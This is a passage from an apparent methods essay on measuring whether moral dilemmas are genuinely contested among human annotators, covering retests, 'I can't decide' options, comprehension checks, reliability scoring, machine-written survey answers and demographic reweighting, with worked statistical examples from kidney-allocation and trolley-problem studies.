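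Boerstler and colleagues also trained statistical models to imitate each participant and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, predictions from models of the same person trained on different sessions matched about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for models of different people. People might therefore seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

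That comparison probably understates how consistent people are. The models compared within one person were each trained on a single session, while the models compared across people were trained on all of each person's sessions. Models trained on less data make more mistakes, which lowers their agreement. Even for a simulated participant who followed fixed rules, models trained on different sessions agreed only 89 percent of the time.

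Both papers have limited samples. Boerstler and colleagues' participants were mostly in the United States, and people who keep coming back for two weeks may be unusually conscientious. Neither paper covers everyday conflicts like the tuition question.

Few annotation projects collect the data needed for such estimates. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) reviewed work on language data and found that researchers rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves. They recommend measuring this self-agreement as well as agreement between annotators. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes questioning people repeatedly about kidney allocation to capture "deeply held views rather than fleeting judgments".

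An evaluator can retest the dilemmas that passed the vote once, instead of running ten sessions for every dilemma. The retest would show which dilemmas split evenly mainly because annotators wavered. It doesn't have to lose many annotators, either. About 90 percent of the people Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong could invite back returned for the second round, although many of them then failed an attention check.

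### Correcting a split for wavering

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses repeated questions to remove inconsistency from labels. It defines an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked many times, and estimates the chance that a recorded label differs from it. Many datasets already contain suitable repeats because their makers asked some questions twice to check that annotators were paying attention. For other datasets, the paper approximates this chance from the overall pattern of answers.

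The correction lowered the measured performance of software that detects toxic comments from 0.95 to 0.73, on a standard score where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The higher figure compares the software's predictions with a single combined label for each comment, and the lower one compares them with individual annotators' primary labels.

An evaluator can apply the same idea to the split on a dilemma. In the simplest version, every annotator has a primary answer and gives the other one with probability f. If P is the share of people whose primary answer is A, the expected share of votes for A is p = P(1 − f) + (1 − P)f, so

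P = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

On the kidney pair that split 72 to 28, people departed from their usual choice about 12 percent of the time. Correcting for this gives a split of 79 to 21. Such departures pull splits toward 50 to 50, so they can make a dilemma look more contested than it would if everyone gave their usual answer. For example, if people depart from their usual choice 10 percent of the time, a pool that votes 67 to 33 has usual answers that divide about 71 to 29, just outside the 70 percent limit.

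The correction leaves a 50 to 50 split unchanged, whatever the value of f, so it can't show whether the split comes from two camps with firm opposing views or from people guessing. It also assumes that everyone has a primary answer, but someone who is completely torn has none. Counting half of that person's answers as errors would hide that they are torn, which is what the evaluator wants to know. Plank lists an annotator's uncertainty as a source of legitimate variation, alongside ambiguity, genuine disagreement and questions with several correct answers.

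### Letting annotators decline to choose

Offering a third answer, such as "I can't decide", takes less work than a retest because it can reveal indecision in one round. Suppose 100 annotators from each of the two pools judge the tuition question with this option. The pool with two camps might split 49 to 48, with three undecided, while the pool of guessers might split 8 to 7, with 85 undecided.

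People choose a third answer for many reasons. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compare language models with people on choices about who should get a kidney, where one answer is to flip a coin. They mention that people may be undecided because the moral considerations conflict, because the patients are hard to tell apart morally, or because they don't want to control what happens to others.

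One of their experiments used data that McElfresh and colleagues had collected from 132 people, each of whom judged 40 pairs of patients. One version of the data has only the two patients as answers, and the other adds a coin flip. Four language models that never chose the coin flip matched 54 to 58 percent of the human answers in the two-answer version and 41 to 46 percent in the three-answer version. This drop would suggest that people chose the coin flip roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time, assuming the models matched the remaining answers as often as they did in the two-answer version.

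Dickerson and colleagues also report human answers to 14 other pairs. Nine differed in only one feature, such as age, and five involved trade-offs. People chose the coin at fairly similar rates across the pairs. If they had used it mainly for close calls, they should have chosen it more often on the trade-offs. Some people may believe that every patient deserves an equal chance. For them, choosing the coin expresses a firm moral view, and they would probably give the same answer on a retest.

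The wording of the third answer therefore matters. Dickerson and colleagues tried four alternatives to the coin flip, though only on language models: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or "I need more information". An annotator could sincerely choose one of these and reject the other three. If an evaluator offers only "unsure", all these views fall into one category, along with the answers of people who want to finish quickly.

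Letting annotators answer "I can't decide" can also change the split among those who do choose. Suppose 100 annotators split 60 to 40 in favor of A when forced to choose, but with the third option 55 choose A, 15 choose B and 30 are undecided. The split among those who chose is now 79 to 21. Most of the people who chose B when forced to had no settled preference for it. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether the certificate covers all annotators or only the decided ones.

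A sensible design forces a random half of the annotators to choose and gives the other half several carefully worded ways to decline. The forced votes can then be compared with those of a model that also has to choose, and the other half's responses show how many people would rather not choose.

### The dispute over forced choices

The Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars, made visitors choose which group would die, even if they thought age or status should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that this design created the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. In their studies, people could also ask for a car that treats everyone equally, and most did.

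There is a good case for forcing a choice, since a car that can't stop will hit somebody and abstaining isn't possible. Indifference would also show up in the averages, because visitors who ignored age would spare the young only half the time. Visitors overall spared the young about 74.5 percent of the time, so many must have had at least a slight leaning.

A forced choice doesn't show how strongly people lean towards an answer, or whether they think that leaning ought to count. Suppose everyone believes that self-driving cars should ignore age, but would save the younger person if they had to choose. A forced choice would then show unanimous support for sparing the young, while a survey that offers equal treatment as an option would show unanimous support for equality. Both results would be accurate because the questions differ. A retest wouldn't show how strong the leaning is either, since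 people can follow a weak one every time.

A forced vote can split evenly and stay stable over time even when most people think neither option is better, if each has a slight personal reason for picking one. The result would look like two camps with firm views, although hardly anyone would defend their choice with conviction.

### Confidence and response times

Confidence ratings can help detect weak preferences. If annotators on both sides are very sure, the split probably reflects firm opposing views. If most are unsure, an even split may come from weak preferences, even if a retest gives the same answers. But people use confidence scales differently, so the ratings are most useful when the same annotators also rate clear-cut dilemmas.

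Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong considered whether growing confidence could explain the changes in their participants' ratings. They didn't measure confidence, but people who became surer should have moved toward the ends of the scale. Among the ratings that changed without touching or crossing the midpoint, 45 percent became more extreme, close to the half expected if confidence had played no part.

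Response times are another clue because people tend to take longer over close calls. Boerstler and colleagues found that on each of the three controversial kidney pairs, the median response time was eight seconds when people departed from their usual choice and six seconds when they kept to it. On the most evenly divided pair, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds. If haste had caused the departures, they would have been faster than the usual choices. A slow answer could still have other causes, such as distraction.

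Boerstler and colleagues also looked for close calls more directly. They used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, such as years gained or time spent waiting, and added up the weights to score each patient. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between the score gap and stability. This result is partly circular, because the weights were estimated partly from answers to the repeated pairs. If someone kept switching between two patients, the model would tend to give those patients similar scores.

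### Camps, torn individuals and indifference

An even split can therefore come from opposed camps, from people who are each torn between the options, or from people who don't care which option wins. Real pools will usually mix these types. The table lists the signs expected from each type on an evenly split dilemma.

| Sign | Opposed camps | Torn individuals | Indifferent individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
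| Retest agreement | Near 100 percent | Closer to 50 percent | Closer to 50 percent |
| Use of a third answer | Rare | Often "I can't decide" | Often "they are equally good" |
| Confidence in the chosen option | High on both sides | Low | Low |
| Response time | Usually short | Long | Usually short |

A small change to the dilemma may help separate annotators who are torn from those who are indifferent. If an annotator thinks two patients have exactly equal claims to a kidney, one extra year of life for patient A should settle the choice. An annotator torn between A's dependents and B's longer life expectancy may still find it just as hard.

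A dilemma may lack a dominant answer because it divides people into camps or because it leaves each of them torn, and the two kinds suit different tests. When people form camps, a model's choice matches one side of a real dispute, and the evaluator can find out who else holds that view. If most people are torn, the choice doesn't align the model with any group, so it may be more informative to check whether the model's response reflects the difficulty of the question. A dilemma on which everyone is indifferent suits neither test well, because little seems to be at stake.

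Inconsistent answers alone do not show that a participant was confused. The kidney participants who wavered on the controversial pairs were almost perfectly consistent on the easy ones, in the same sessions and on the same kind of screen. They also had to confirm every choice, and on each repeated pair they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. Close choices on the controversial pairs would explain this pattern much more easily than careless reading would.

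Consistency also does not rule out confusion. An annotator who overlooks the narrator's two children in the tuition question may overlook them again two weeks later and give the same firm answer both times.

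## Separating opposing views from misreading and carelessness

Misreading can make a clear-cut dilemma look evenly divided. Suppose 95 percent of a pool would choose option A if they understood the text, but 45 percent of annotators misread it in a way that reverses their answer. The supporters who read correctly and the opponents who misread then choose option A, and together they make up 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.45, or 54.5 percent, of the pool.

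Random guessing distorts the vote less than misreading does. If half of the annotators guess and the other half split 90 to 10, option A still gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70 percent. Guessers pick the answer they would have given anyway half the time, so it takes twice as many guessers as misreaders to shift the vote by the same amount. A dilemma that would split careful readers 95 to 5 would instead split 70 to 30 if 28 percent of annotators misread it, or if 56 percent guessed.

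Guessing is also easier to spot than misreading, because bored people rarely guess on just one dilemma. If half of the annotators were guessing throughout, about a quarter of the votes in the pedestrian case would be for running the pedestrian over. Misreading is the greater danger to a certificate because it may affect only the one dilemma with an unclear text, while the same annotators look reliable on everything else.

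Misreading can also hide a real dispute. Suppose annotators would split evenly on the tuition question if they all read it correctly, but 40 percent overlook the narrator's two children and condemn him for not paying. The other 60 percent split evenly, so the total is 70 to 30 against him, and the dilemma looks nearly settled.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied why annotators disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mostly with 450 sentence pairs that had 100 votes each. They found ten sources of disagreement and sorted them into three groups: uncertain meaning, gaps in the instructions and annotators' habits.

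Uncertain meaning often comes from a single word. In one pair, a speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, only holds about 40,000 people. Three of five annotators thought it followed that the place "doesn't hold many people", while the other two thought this contradicted the speaker, since 40,000 is a lot. Gaps in the instructions matter when annotators don't know whether two sentences are about the same thing. Annotators also tend, out of habit, to ignore small additions. When one sentence added "said the report" to a claim about empty hospital beds, 97 of 100 annotators said it followed from the original, which mentions no report.

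Jiang and de Marneffe classified about two-thirds of the reasons for disagreement as uncertain meaning and a fifth as problems with the instructions. They inferred these reasons from the sentences without asking the annotators, so the shares are rough. They also found that unclear text doesn't always split annotators. In 18 percent of the pairs where the label depended on the meaning of a word, at least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label.

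Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, studied disagreements about whether tweets are offensive, which is closer to a moral judgment. They sorted the disagreements into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. An evaluator who certifies a dilemma as contested is claiming that the annotators' disagreement comes from subjectivity.

The table lists the main sources of confusion for moral dilemmas, with invented examples.

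| Source | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | "Help with the cost" of graduate school could mean a small gift or the full fees | State the amount |
| Missing facts | Some annotators assume the brother can take out a loan, others that he will lose his place | State whether he can borrow |
| Beliefs about consequences | Annotators disagree about whether a patient who doesn't know her prognosis will live longer | State the outcome, or ask what annotators expect |
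| Order and framing | One version speaks of saving 200 people out of 600, another of letting 400 die | Vary the order and wording at random |
| Inattention | An annotator skims past the narrator's two children | Ask about the content |
| Machine-written answers | A worker pastes the dilemma into a chatbot and submits its verdict | Recruit people whose identity the evaluator can confirm |

Annotators can understand a dilemma correctly and still disagree because they predict different consequences. Suppose the dilemma is whether to tell a patient her prognosis. If the annotators who think she would live longer without knowing would withhold it, and all the others would tell her, the two groups may hold the same values. Asking annotators what they expect to happen would reveal this, while counting their votes would not.

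Each fact added to a dilemma can lead more people to favor one answer. If the text says that the brother can easily borrow the money, more people will probably find it acceptable not to pay. The evaluator then has a different dilemma and needs to collect new votes on it.

Simplifying a story to help annotators may also remove part of what makes it hard for a model. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that highlight the morally relevant features for the reader. When they hid those features among irrelevant details, several language models did significantly worse than people at finding them.

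### Testing comprehension

A retest won't catch a misreading that an annotator repeats. Chew and colleagues give the example of two annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive. One of them always misses the sarcasm in "Whatever you say, boss" and marks it as inoffensive. From the labels alone, the two seem to have different standards for what is offensive. Asking them whether the speaker was being sarcastic would reveal the misreading.

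Good comprehension questions have factual answers and cover the details most likely to change someone's verdict, such as how many children the narrator has. They should come after the vote, because asking about the children beforehand would draw attention to them. One question isn't enough, since an annotator who guesses among four answers will get it right a quarter of the time. With three questions, the chance of guessing them all correctly is under 2 percent.

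The screening questions must not test moral views. Asking whether the narrator owed his brother anything and excluding annotators who gave the "wrong" answer would remove one side of the dispute.

If only a few annotators fail, the evaluator can reasonably exclude them and report the split with and without their votes. If many fail the same question, the text is probably at fault, and it is better to rewrite it and recruit new annotators. Excluding a large group also changes the makeup of the pool, because some kinds of annotators, such as those reading in a second language, may fail more often.

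Even careful readers often have trouble with carefully prepared material. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 709 fables, each with five possible morals, one of them the original author's or translator's. Two native English speakers with graduate-level education judged each fable independently, and could pick several morals if these seemed equally valid. When both answered wrongly, the researchers flagged the fable as ambiguous and reviewed it. In all, 152 fables (21 percent) needed at least one option replaced, in some cases because the original moral was outdated.

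Marcuzzo and colleagues could use the answers themselves to find faulty items because each fable has an intended moral. A dilemma has no intended answer, so a split verdict doesn't show that the text is faulty, and only the factual questions can reveal such faults.

### Changing the wording and the order

When an evaluator rewrites a dilemma, comprehension questions can show whether readers still understand the same story. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific and randomly assigned each to read five dilemmas, either as original forum posts or as rewritten versions. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about who the narrator was, what kind of issue was at stake, how many people were involved and which action was in dispute. Depending on the question, 86 to 92 percent of readers of the rewritten versions gave the most common answer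 among readers of the originals.

These results suggest that most readers understood the outline of the stories. Even if the remaining 14 percent on the worst question had all reversed their verdict because they misread the text, a 95 to 5 dilemma would only have become 82 to 18. But someone who missed the two children in the tuition question could still answer all of these questions correctly. Each group read at most 250 texts, far fewer than the 1,618 dilemmas in the dataset, so the results test the rewriting method, not each dilemma. The paper doesn't report how often readers of the original chose their own group's most common answer, which would show how much of the mismatch was due to the rewriting.

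Two versions can also describe the same facts and produce different votes. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the classic example. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain programme. When the researchers described the certain programme as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 percent of a second group chose it.

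If an evaluator gave each version to half of the annotators and pooled the votes, the split would be about 47 to 53. The dilemma would look contested even though neither version would pass the 70 percent rule. The evaluator should therefore report the split for each version and certify the dilemma only if every version passes.

Swapping the order of the options reveals whether annotators pick by position. Suppose 20 percent of annotators always choose the first option and the rest favour A by 90 to 10. A will get 92 percent of the votes when it comes first and 72 percent when it comes second. The 20-point difference equals the share of annotators who pick by position. Averaging the two orders gives A 82 percent, the same as if those annotators had chosen at random.

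These comparisons need many annotators. With 50 per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes about 400 per version. Few evaluators can afford that for every dilemma, but they can randomize the order of the options across a set of 100 dilemmas and average the differences, which will reveal a general habit of picking the first option. Wording effects are harder to find this way because they may be specific to one dilemma.

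### Asking what is missing

An annotator who lacks an important fact has to invent it or guess, unless the survey offers "I need more information" as an answer. Forum users have that option, and Lourie and colleagues found that it made up 2.1 percent of the judgments in a sample of 2,500 Scruples anecdotes. The true figure was probably closer to 2.5 percent, because in a hand-checked sample their software missed 22 percent of such verdicts and occasionally identified one incorrectly.

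The low figure doesn't show that the stories were complete. A reader who is missing a fact can ask about it without giving a verdict, or move on to another post. The average can also be low even when some stories leave out a needed fact. In one story, the poster had designed a gym routine around a single machine and asked whether this was bad etiquette. Two of the nine judgments were requests for more information, although Lourie and colleagues present the story as a clean-cut example.

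The evaluator should also ask annotators which fact they need. If 20 out of 100 want to know whether the brother can get a loan, the evaluator should add that information to the text and run the vote again. If 20 people ask for 20 different facts, some of them may just be avoiding the choice, and adding all the facts would make the text unwieldy.

If annotators can ask for more information, the model being tested should be able to as well. Kilov and colleagues found that existing tests of moral competence do too little to check whether models notice when information is missing.

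### Reading annotators' reasons

Comprehension questions catch only the misreadings that the evaluator thought of, but written reasons can reveal others. An annotator who writes "he has nobody else to support" has clearly missed the children, even if no question covered them.

Reasons can also show that two conflicting answers are both sensible. Homayounirad and colleagues describe an argument that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked it to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. The first may have been thinking of equal opportunities for everyone, and the second of a government that solves problems more effectively. Without such reasons, the difference in labels might look like a mistake.

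In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used written reasons to test systematically for errors. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same four people saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

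The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. In one pair of sentences, the first says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". In the second round, the same annotator rejected that explanation, presumably after noticing that a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other annotators accepted it.

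Annotators stood by 89 percent of their own explanations. Of the 878 different labels given to the 500 pairs, 129, or about 15 percent, were errors by this definition. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50. Some of the disagreement therefore came from mistakes, but much of it remained after annotators had checked their own work.

Annotators could read everyone's explanations before they reconsidered their own, so colleagues may have persuaded some who had not made a mistake. This matters more for moral dilemmas, where a person can change their mind after hearing a good argument. It would be safer to show annotators the text and their own explanation before showing them other people's.

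Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, under which an explanation survives only if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. This left 1.28 labels per pair. With a moral dilemma, the rule could hide real disagreement if judges approve only of reasons for their own side. In a pool that divides 60 to 40, a majority reason would then survive about 65 percent of the time and a minority reason about 35 percent. The surviving votes would divide about 73 to 27, so a contested dilemma would fail the 70 percent rule. If other people have to judge, the evaluator should ask them whether the reason fits the facts in the text, not whether it is a good reason.

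A reanalysis of these data by Chew and colleagues suggests that who judges does matter. The four annotators differed considerably in how readily they accepted explanations, and some accepted explanations from certain other annotators more often than their own general strictness would predict. They may have shared an interpretation with those annotators, but, as Chew and colleagues point out, they might also have shared a shortcut or learned from the same training examples.

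Chew and colleagues also found that annotators were less likely to reject their own explanations on pairs the researchers classed as ambiguous, even though these pairs produced far more departures from the consensus. This fits the idea that people had settled on different readings and stuck to them. But the researchers identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves, and with only four annotators, one unusual person can strongly affect the results.

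Each annotator using this method spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about five minutes per pair of sentences. At $15 an hour, each pair costs about $1.23 per annotator, five times the cost assumed earlier for a single vote. To limit the cost, an evaluator could collect reasons from only ten annotators per dilemma. If 45 percent of people misread the text and half of those showed it in their reasons, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one of the ten reasons revealed a misreading.

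### Scoring annotators by agreement

A cheaper approach is to estimate each annotator's reliability from the votes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method, which assumes that every item has one unknown true answer and that each annotator has characteristic error rates. The method starts by treating the majority's answers as true. It uses those answers to estimate each annotator's error rates, then recalculates the probable true answers, giving more weight to reliable annotators. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

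In a simple version with two options, each annotator has a single accuracy a, and their vote gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). The vote of someone who is right 90 percent of the time counts about five times as much as the vote of someone who is right 60 percent of the time. The vote of someone who is right 50 percent of the time gets a weight of zero, because it is no better than a coin toss.

Lourie and colleagues used a related method, Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), to vet workers for the action pairs in Scruples. MACE assumes that on each item an annotator either reports the true answer or picks an answer out of habit, regardless of the item. It scores each annotator's reliability as the estimated chance that they report the true answer.

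These methods work well for questions of fact, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. On a contested dilemma, assuming one true answer can make people with a minority moral view look like careless workers. Suppose 100 annotators answer 20 questions: ten clear-cut dilemmas, on which they all agree, and ten dilemmas about family duty. On the family dilemmas, 60 annotators always put their own children first and 40 always put the wider family first. The majority's answers fit the simple model best, so those 60 people get a perfect score. The other 40 match the "true" answer on exactly half of the 20 questions, so their votes get a weight of zero. The weighted vote on the family dilemmas is then unanimous, even though the annotators split 60 to 40.

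The model gives these 40 people the same score it would give someone who tossed a coin on all 20 questions. Clear-cut dilemmas make them easy to tell apart, because the coin tosser would get about half of those wrong. The remedy is to score annotators only on clear-cut dilemmas or factual checks, and to finalize the scores before looking at any other votes.

For example, the evaluator could require annotators to agree with the majority on at least eight of ten clear-cut dilemmas. If attentive people agree 97 percent of the time on each dilemma, nearly all of them will pass, compared with about 5 percent of people who choose between two answers at random. Allowing two misses avoids excluding people for an unusual opinion on one question. The clear-cut dilemmas should also be unrelated to the dispute, because people who reject one common view about family duty, for instance, may reject several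 others on the same subject. Factual checks are safer still, because no moral view can make someone fail them.

### Answers written by language models

Language models undermine the assumption behind all of these checks, that a careless annotator will make mistakes that a careful one wouldn't. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to complete surveys. The program kept to an invented demographic profile, took account of its earlier answers, and passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks.

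That result doesn't show how many survey answers already come from such programs. Evidence on actual use is mostly about people who ask a chatbot for help. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that about a third of the participants recruited online said they had used a language model for open-ended survey questions. Annotators probably use chatbots more for written reasons than for votes, since clicking on an option takes less effort than asking a chatbot about it.

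Unlike guesses, machine-written answers are likely to favour one side of a split. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo and colleagues found that even the models closest to the human votes often settled on a single verdict on dilemmas that divided people. Giving the model an invented age and gender didn't help. The average gap between human and model votes was 29 percentage points with such a profile, compared with 25 for GPT-4o-mini without one.

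Suppose 20 of 100 answers come from models that all choose option B. If 75 percent of the human answers favour A, the combined vote will be 60 to 40, and the dilemma will wrongly pass the 70 percent rule. If the human answers are evenly divided, 50 such model answers out of 100 would produce a vote of 75 to 25 for B, and a contested dilemma would fail. If the model under test, or a closely related model, wrote some of the "human" answers, the evaluator will also be partly comparing the model with itself.

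Screening can even increase the share of machine-written answers. If language models write 20 percent of the answers and pass every check, while 80 percent of the real people pass, the machine-written share rises to nearly 24 percent after screening. A program that stores its answers could also repeat them on a retest and so look like a person with firm views.

Blocking paste may stop a worker who copies answers from a chatbot, but not a program that controls the browser. A better safeguard is to recruit some annotators whose identity the evaluator can confirm, have them vote under supervision, and compare their votes with the online panel's. With 100 people in each group, the difference between the groups on a single dilemma has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the comparison works best across a whole set of dilemmas.

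The judgments in Scruples are unlikely to be machine-written because they date from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots that could write convincing answers were widely available. If a new online panel divides very differently on the same text, some of its answers may be machine-written, or the two groups may hold different views.

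## How the result depends on who is asked

Suppose 90 percent of the people in one town would choose option A in a dilemma, but only 10 percent in a second town would. If an evaluator recruits equal numbers from each town, about 50 percent of the annotators will choose A. If four-fifths of the annotators come from the first town, about 74 percent will. Under the 70 percent rule, the dilemma is contested in the first pool but not in the second, although 90 percent of the people in each town would make the same choice as one another.

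The dilemma passes whenever the first town supplies between a quarter and three-quarters of the pool. An evaluator who picks the mix of towns after seeing the votes can therefore choose whether it passes, which is a good reason to fix the mix beforehand.

### Splits between groups and within them

The variance of a single vote, p(1 − p), can be divided by group:

p(1 − p) = Σ w_g (p_g − p)² + Σ w_g p_g(1 − p_g)

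Here w_g is a group's share of the pool and p_g is the share of that group choosing A. The first sum measures disagreement between groups, and the second measures disagreement within them. In the equal mix, each town is 40 percentage points from the average, so the part between groups is 0.4², or 0.16. The part within groups is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The total is 0.25, and the difference between the towns accounts for 64 percent of it.

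The disagreement within groups includes wavering as well as firm dissent. If 90 percent of annotators repeated their answer on a retest, wavering would account for 0.05 of the 0.09 within-group disagreement.

For two equal groups in an evenly divided pool, the between-group share of the variance is the square of the gap in their votes. Gaps of 80, 40 and 10 points give shares of 64, 16 and 1 percent. A group difference can therefore seem negligible as a share of variance and still be large as a difference in votes. With a 40-point gap, 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other choose the same option, which is at the limit of the rule.

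Small groups are even easier to miss. If a group making up 5 percent of a pool all choose A and everyone else divides evenly, A gets 52.5 percent of the answers and group membership explains less than 5 percent of the variance. The dilemma is contested in the pool as a whole even though everyone in the small group agrees on the answer.

A certificate should report the overall split, the split within each group and the number of annotators in each group. For example, if 90 percent of 50 annotators from one town and 10 percent of 50 from another chose the same option, the certificate would give those figures alongside the overall 50 percent. Readers could then work out the result for any other mix of the two groups.

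Groups also differ by chance. Two samples of 50 from the same evenly divided pool will differ by about 8 percentage points on average. A sample of ten has an 11 percent chance of splitting 8 to 2 or more unevenly, so an evaluator who reports twelve groups of that size has about a 75 percent chance of finding at least one such split. It is better to choose a few groups in advance and recruit enough people in each. With two evenly split groups, about 68 annotators per group give an 80 percent chance that both will pass the 70 percent rule.

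### Reweighting to a target population

If the annotators don't match the target population, an evaluator can reweight their votes by poststratification, which means multiplying the share of each group that chose A by that group's share of the population and adding the results. For example, an evaluator might have 50 annotators from each of two towns, with 90 percent choosing A in the first town and 10 percent in the second. If four-fifths of the target population lives in the first town and the rest in the second, the estimated share choosing A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent.

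Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because a few people's votes count for more. If 75 of 100 annotators are men and the evaluator reweights their votes to match a population that is half women, the margin of error is about the same as for 75 randomly chosen annotators.

That imbalance is realistic. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, had background details for only about 20,000 of their 70,000 participants, and 75 percent of those 20,000 were men. Reweighting the other roughly 50,000 would require guessing their backgrounds.

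The method also fails when the groups are too small. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and five regions make 120 combinations, or cells. With 100 annotators, at least 20 cells will be empty, and a cell with one person in it can only show 0 or 100 percent. The evaluator can merge cells, or use multilevel regression and poststratification, which uses a statistical model to estimate each cell partly from similar ones and then weights the estimates. Their accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about which cells are similar. If older rural women without a degree hold a view that none of their separate characteristics would predict, a model with few of them in its data will probably miss it.

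Weighting cannot represent people who were never in the sample. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, point out that the 42-country survey reached only people with internet access who could read a national language. Weighting also does not remove self-selection within a demographic cell. Young men who seek out a website about trolley problems may judge differently from other young men, and giving each of them less weight does not correct for that difference.

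### The same dilemma in different countries

Awad and colleagues included only countries where at least 200 people had answered all three problems. Two of the problems were the side-track and footbridge cases, called Switch and Footbridge. In the third, Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so the trolley has to hit the one person to stop. Average approval across the 42 countries was 81 percent for Switch, 72 percent for Loop and 51 percent for Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country.

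Approval levels varied much more between countries. According to the Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020), 82 percent of participants in Germany approved of the sacrifice in Switch, compared with 58 percent in China. For Footbridge, the figures were 66 percent in Vietnam, 49 percent in Germany and 32 percent in China.

Switch would therefore fail the 70 percent rule in Germany and pass in China, where even 200 votes are enough to certify a 58 to 42 split. Footbridge is close to even in Germany. In China, 68 percent were against pushing, which is just under the limit, so certifying the dilemma would take about 1,400 votes. In Vietnam, a majority almost as large favored pushing, and certification would take about 360 votes.

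In an equal mix of Chinese and Vietnamese participants, 49 percent would approve of pushing, the same share as in Germany. From the totals alone, no one could tell a divided country from a mix of two countries that lean in opposite directions. Yet even with a 34-point gap between China and Vietnam, only about 12 percent of the variance in the mixed pool would lie between the countries, and the rest would be among people from the same country.

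The Vietnamese figure is also a reason not to divide the world into East and West. Awad and colleagues note that earlier studies often compared the United States with China or Japan. Those comparisons probably exaggerated the difference between the regions, because the United States is among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice, while China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones.

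Some reported national differences have not been replicated. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (2016) reported that Russians were less accepting of sacrifice than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons in all three problems. A survey with random samples of 1,000 people per country found no gap between Russians and Americans, though Chinese participants were less accepting than either. A review of 14 trolley studies, quoted in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), called the evidence on cultural variation "rather mixed".

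Awad and colleagues' explanation is relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Other research has found that people place less trust in those who endorse sacrifice. Where friends are hard to replace, people may avoid expressing that view, or even holding it. Across 23 countries, relational mobility had a correlation of 0.64 with approval of pushing in Footbridge. It therefore accounts for about 41 percent of the variance in approval rates between countries, but this figure can't be applied to individuals. To illustrate with an assumed value, if national approval rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, country would explain 4 percent of the variance in individual votes on an evenly split dilemma, and relational mobility less than 2 percent.

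#### Cultural difference or confusion

In a second large study, *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested whether the features that sway Americans also sway people elsewhere. They recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries. Among other things, they compared using personal force, such as pushing someone off a footbridge with a pole, with flipping a switch to drop the person through a trapdoor. Participants rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 9.

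Personal force lowered the average rating in every region, by 0.85 points (0.38 standard deviations) in the Eastern countries, 1.10 (0.51) in the Southern and 0.59 (0.29) in the Western. An evaluator who adds personal force to a dilemma can expect approval to fall in any of these regions, but can't tell from the ratings whether the resulting dilemma will be contested. Participants' yes-or-no answers would show the split, but Bago and colleagues analysed only the ratings.

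The study also shows how much screening can change a pool. The main analysis excluded 80.6 percent of participants, mostly because they already knew dilemmas of this kind. Another common reason was confusion, recorded for 19.4 percent of participants in the Eastern countries and 9.4 percent in the Western. Bago and colleagues suggest that one set of dilemmas, about a speedboat, may have been harder to follow outside the United States because it was written for Americans.

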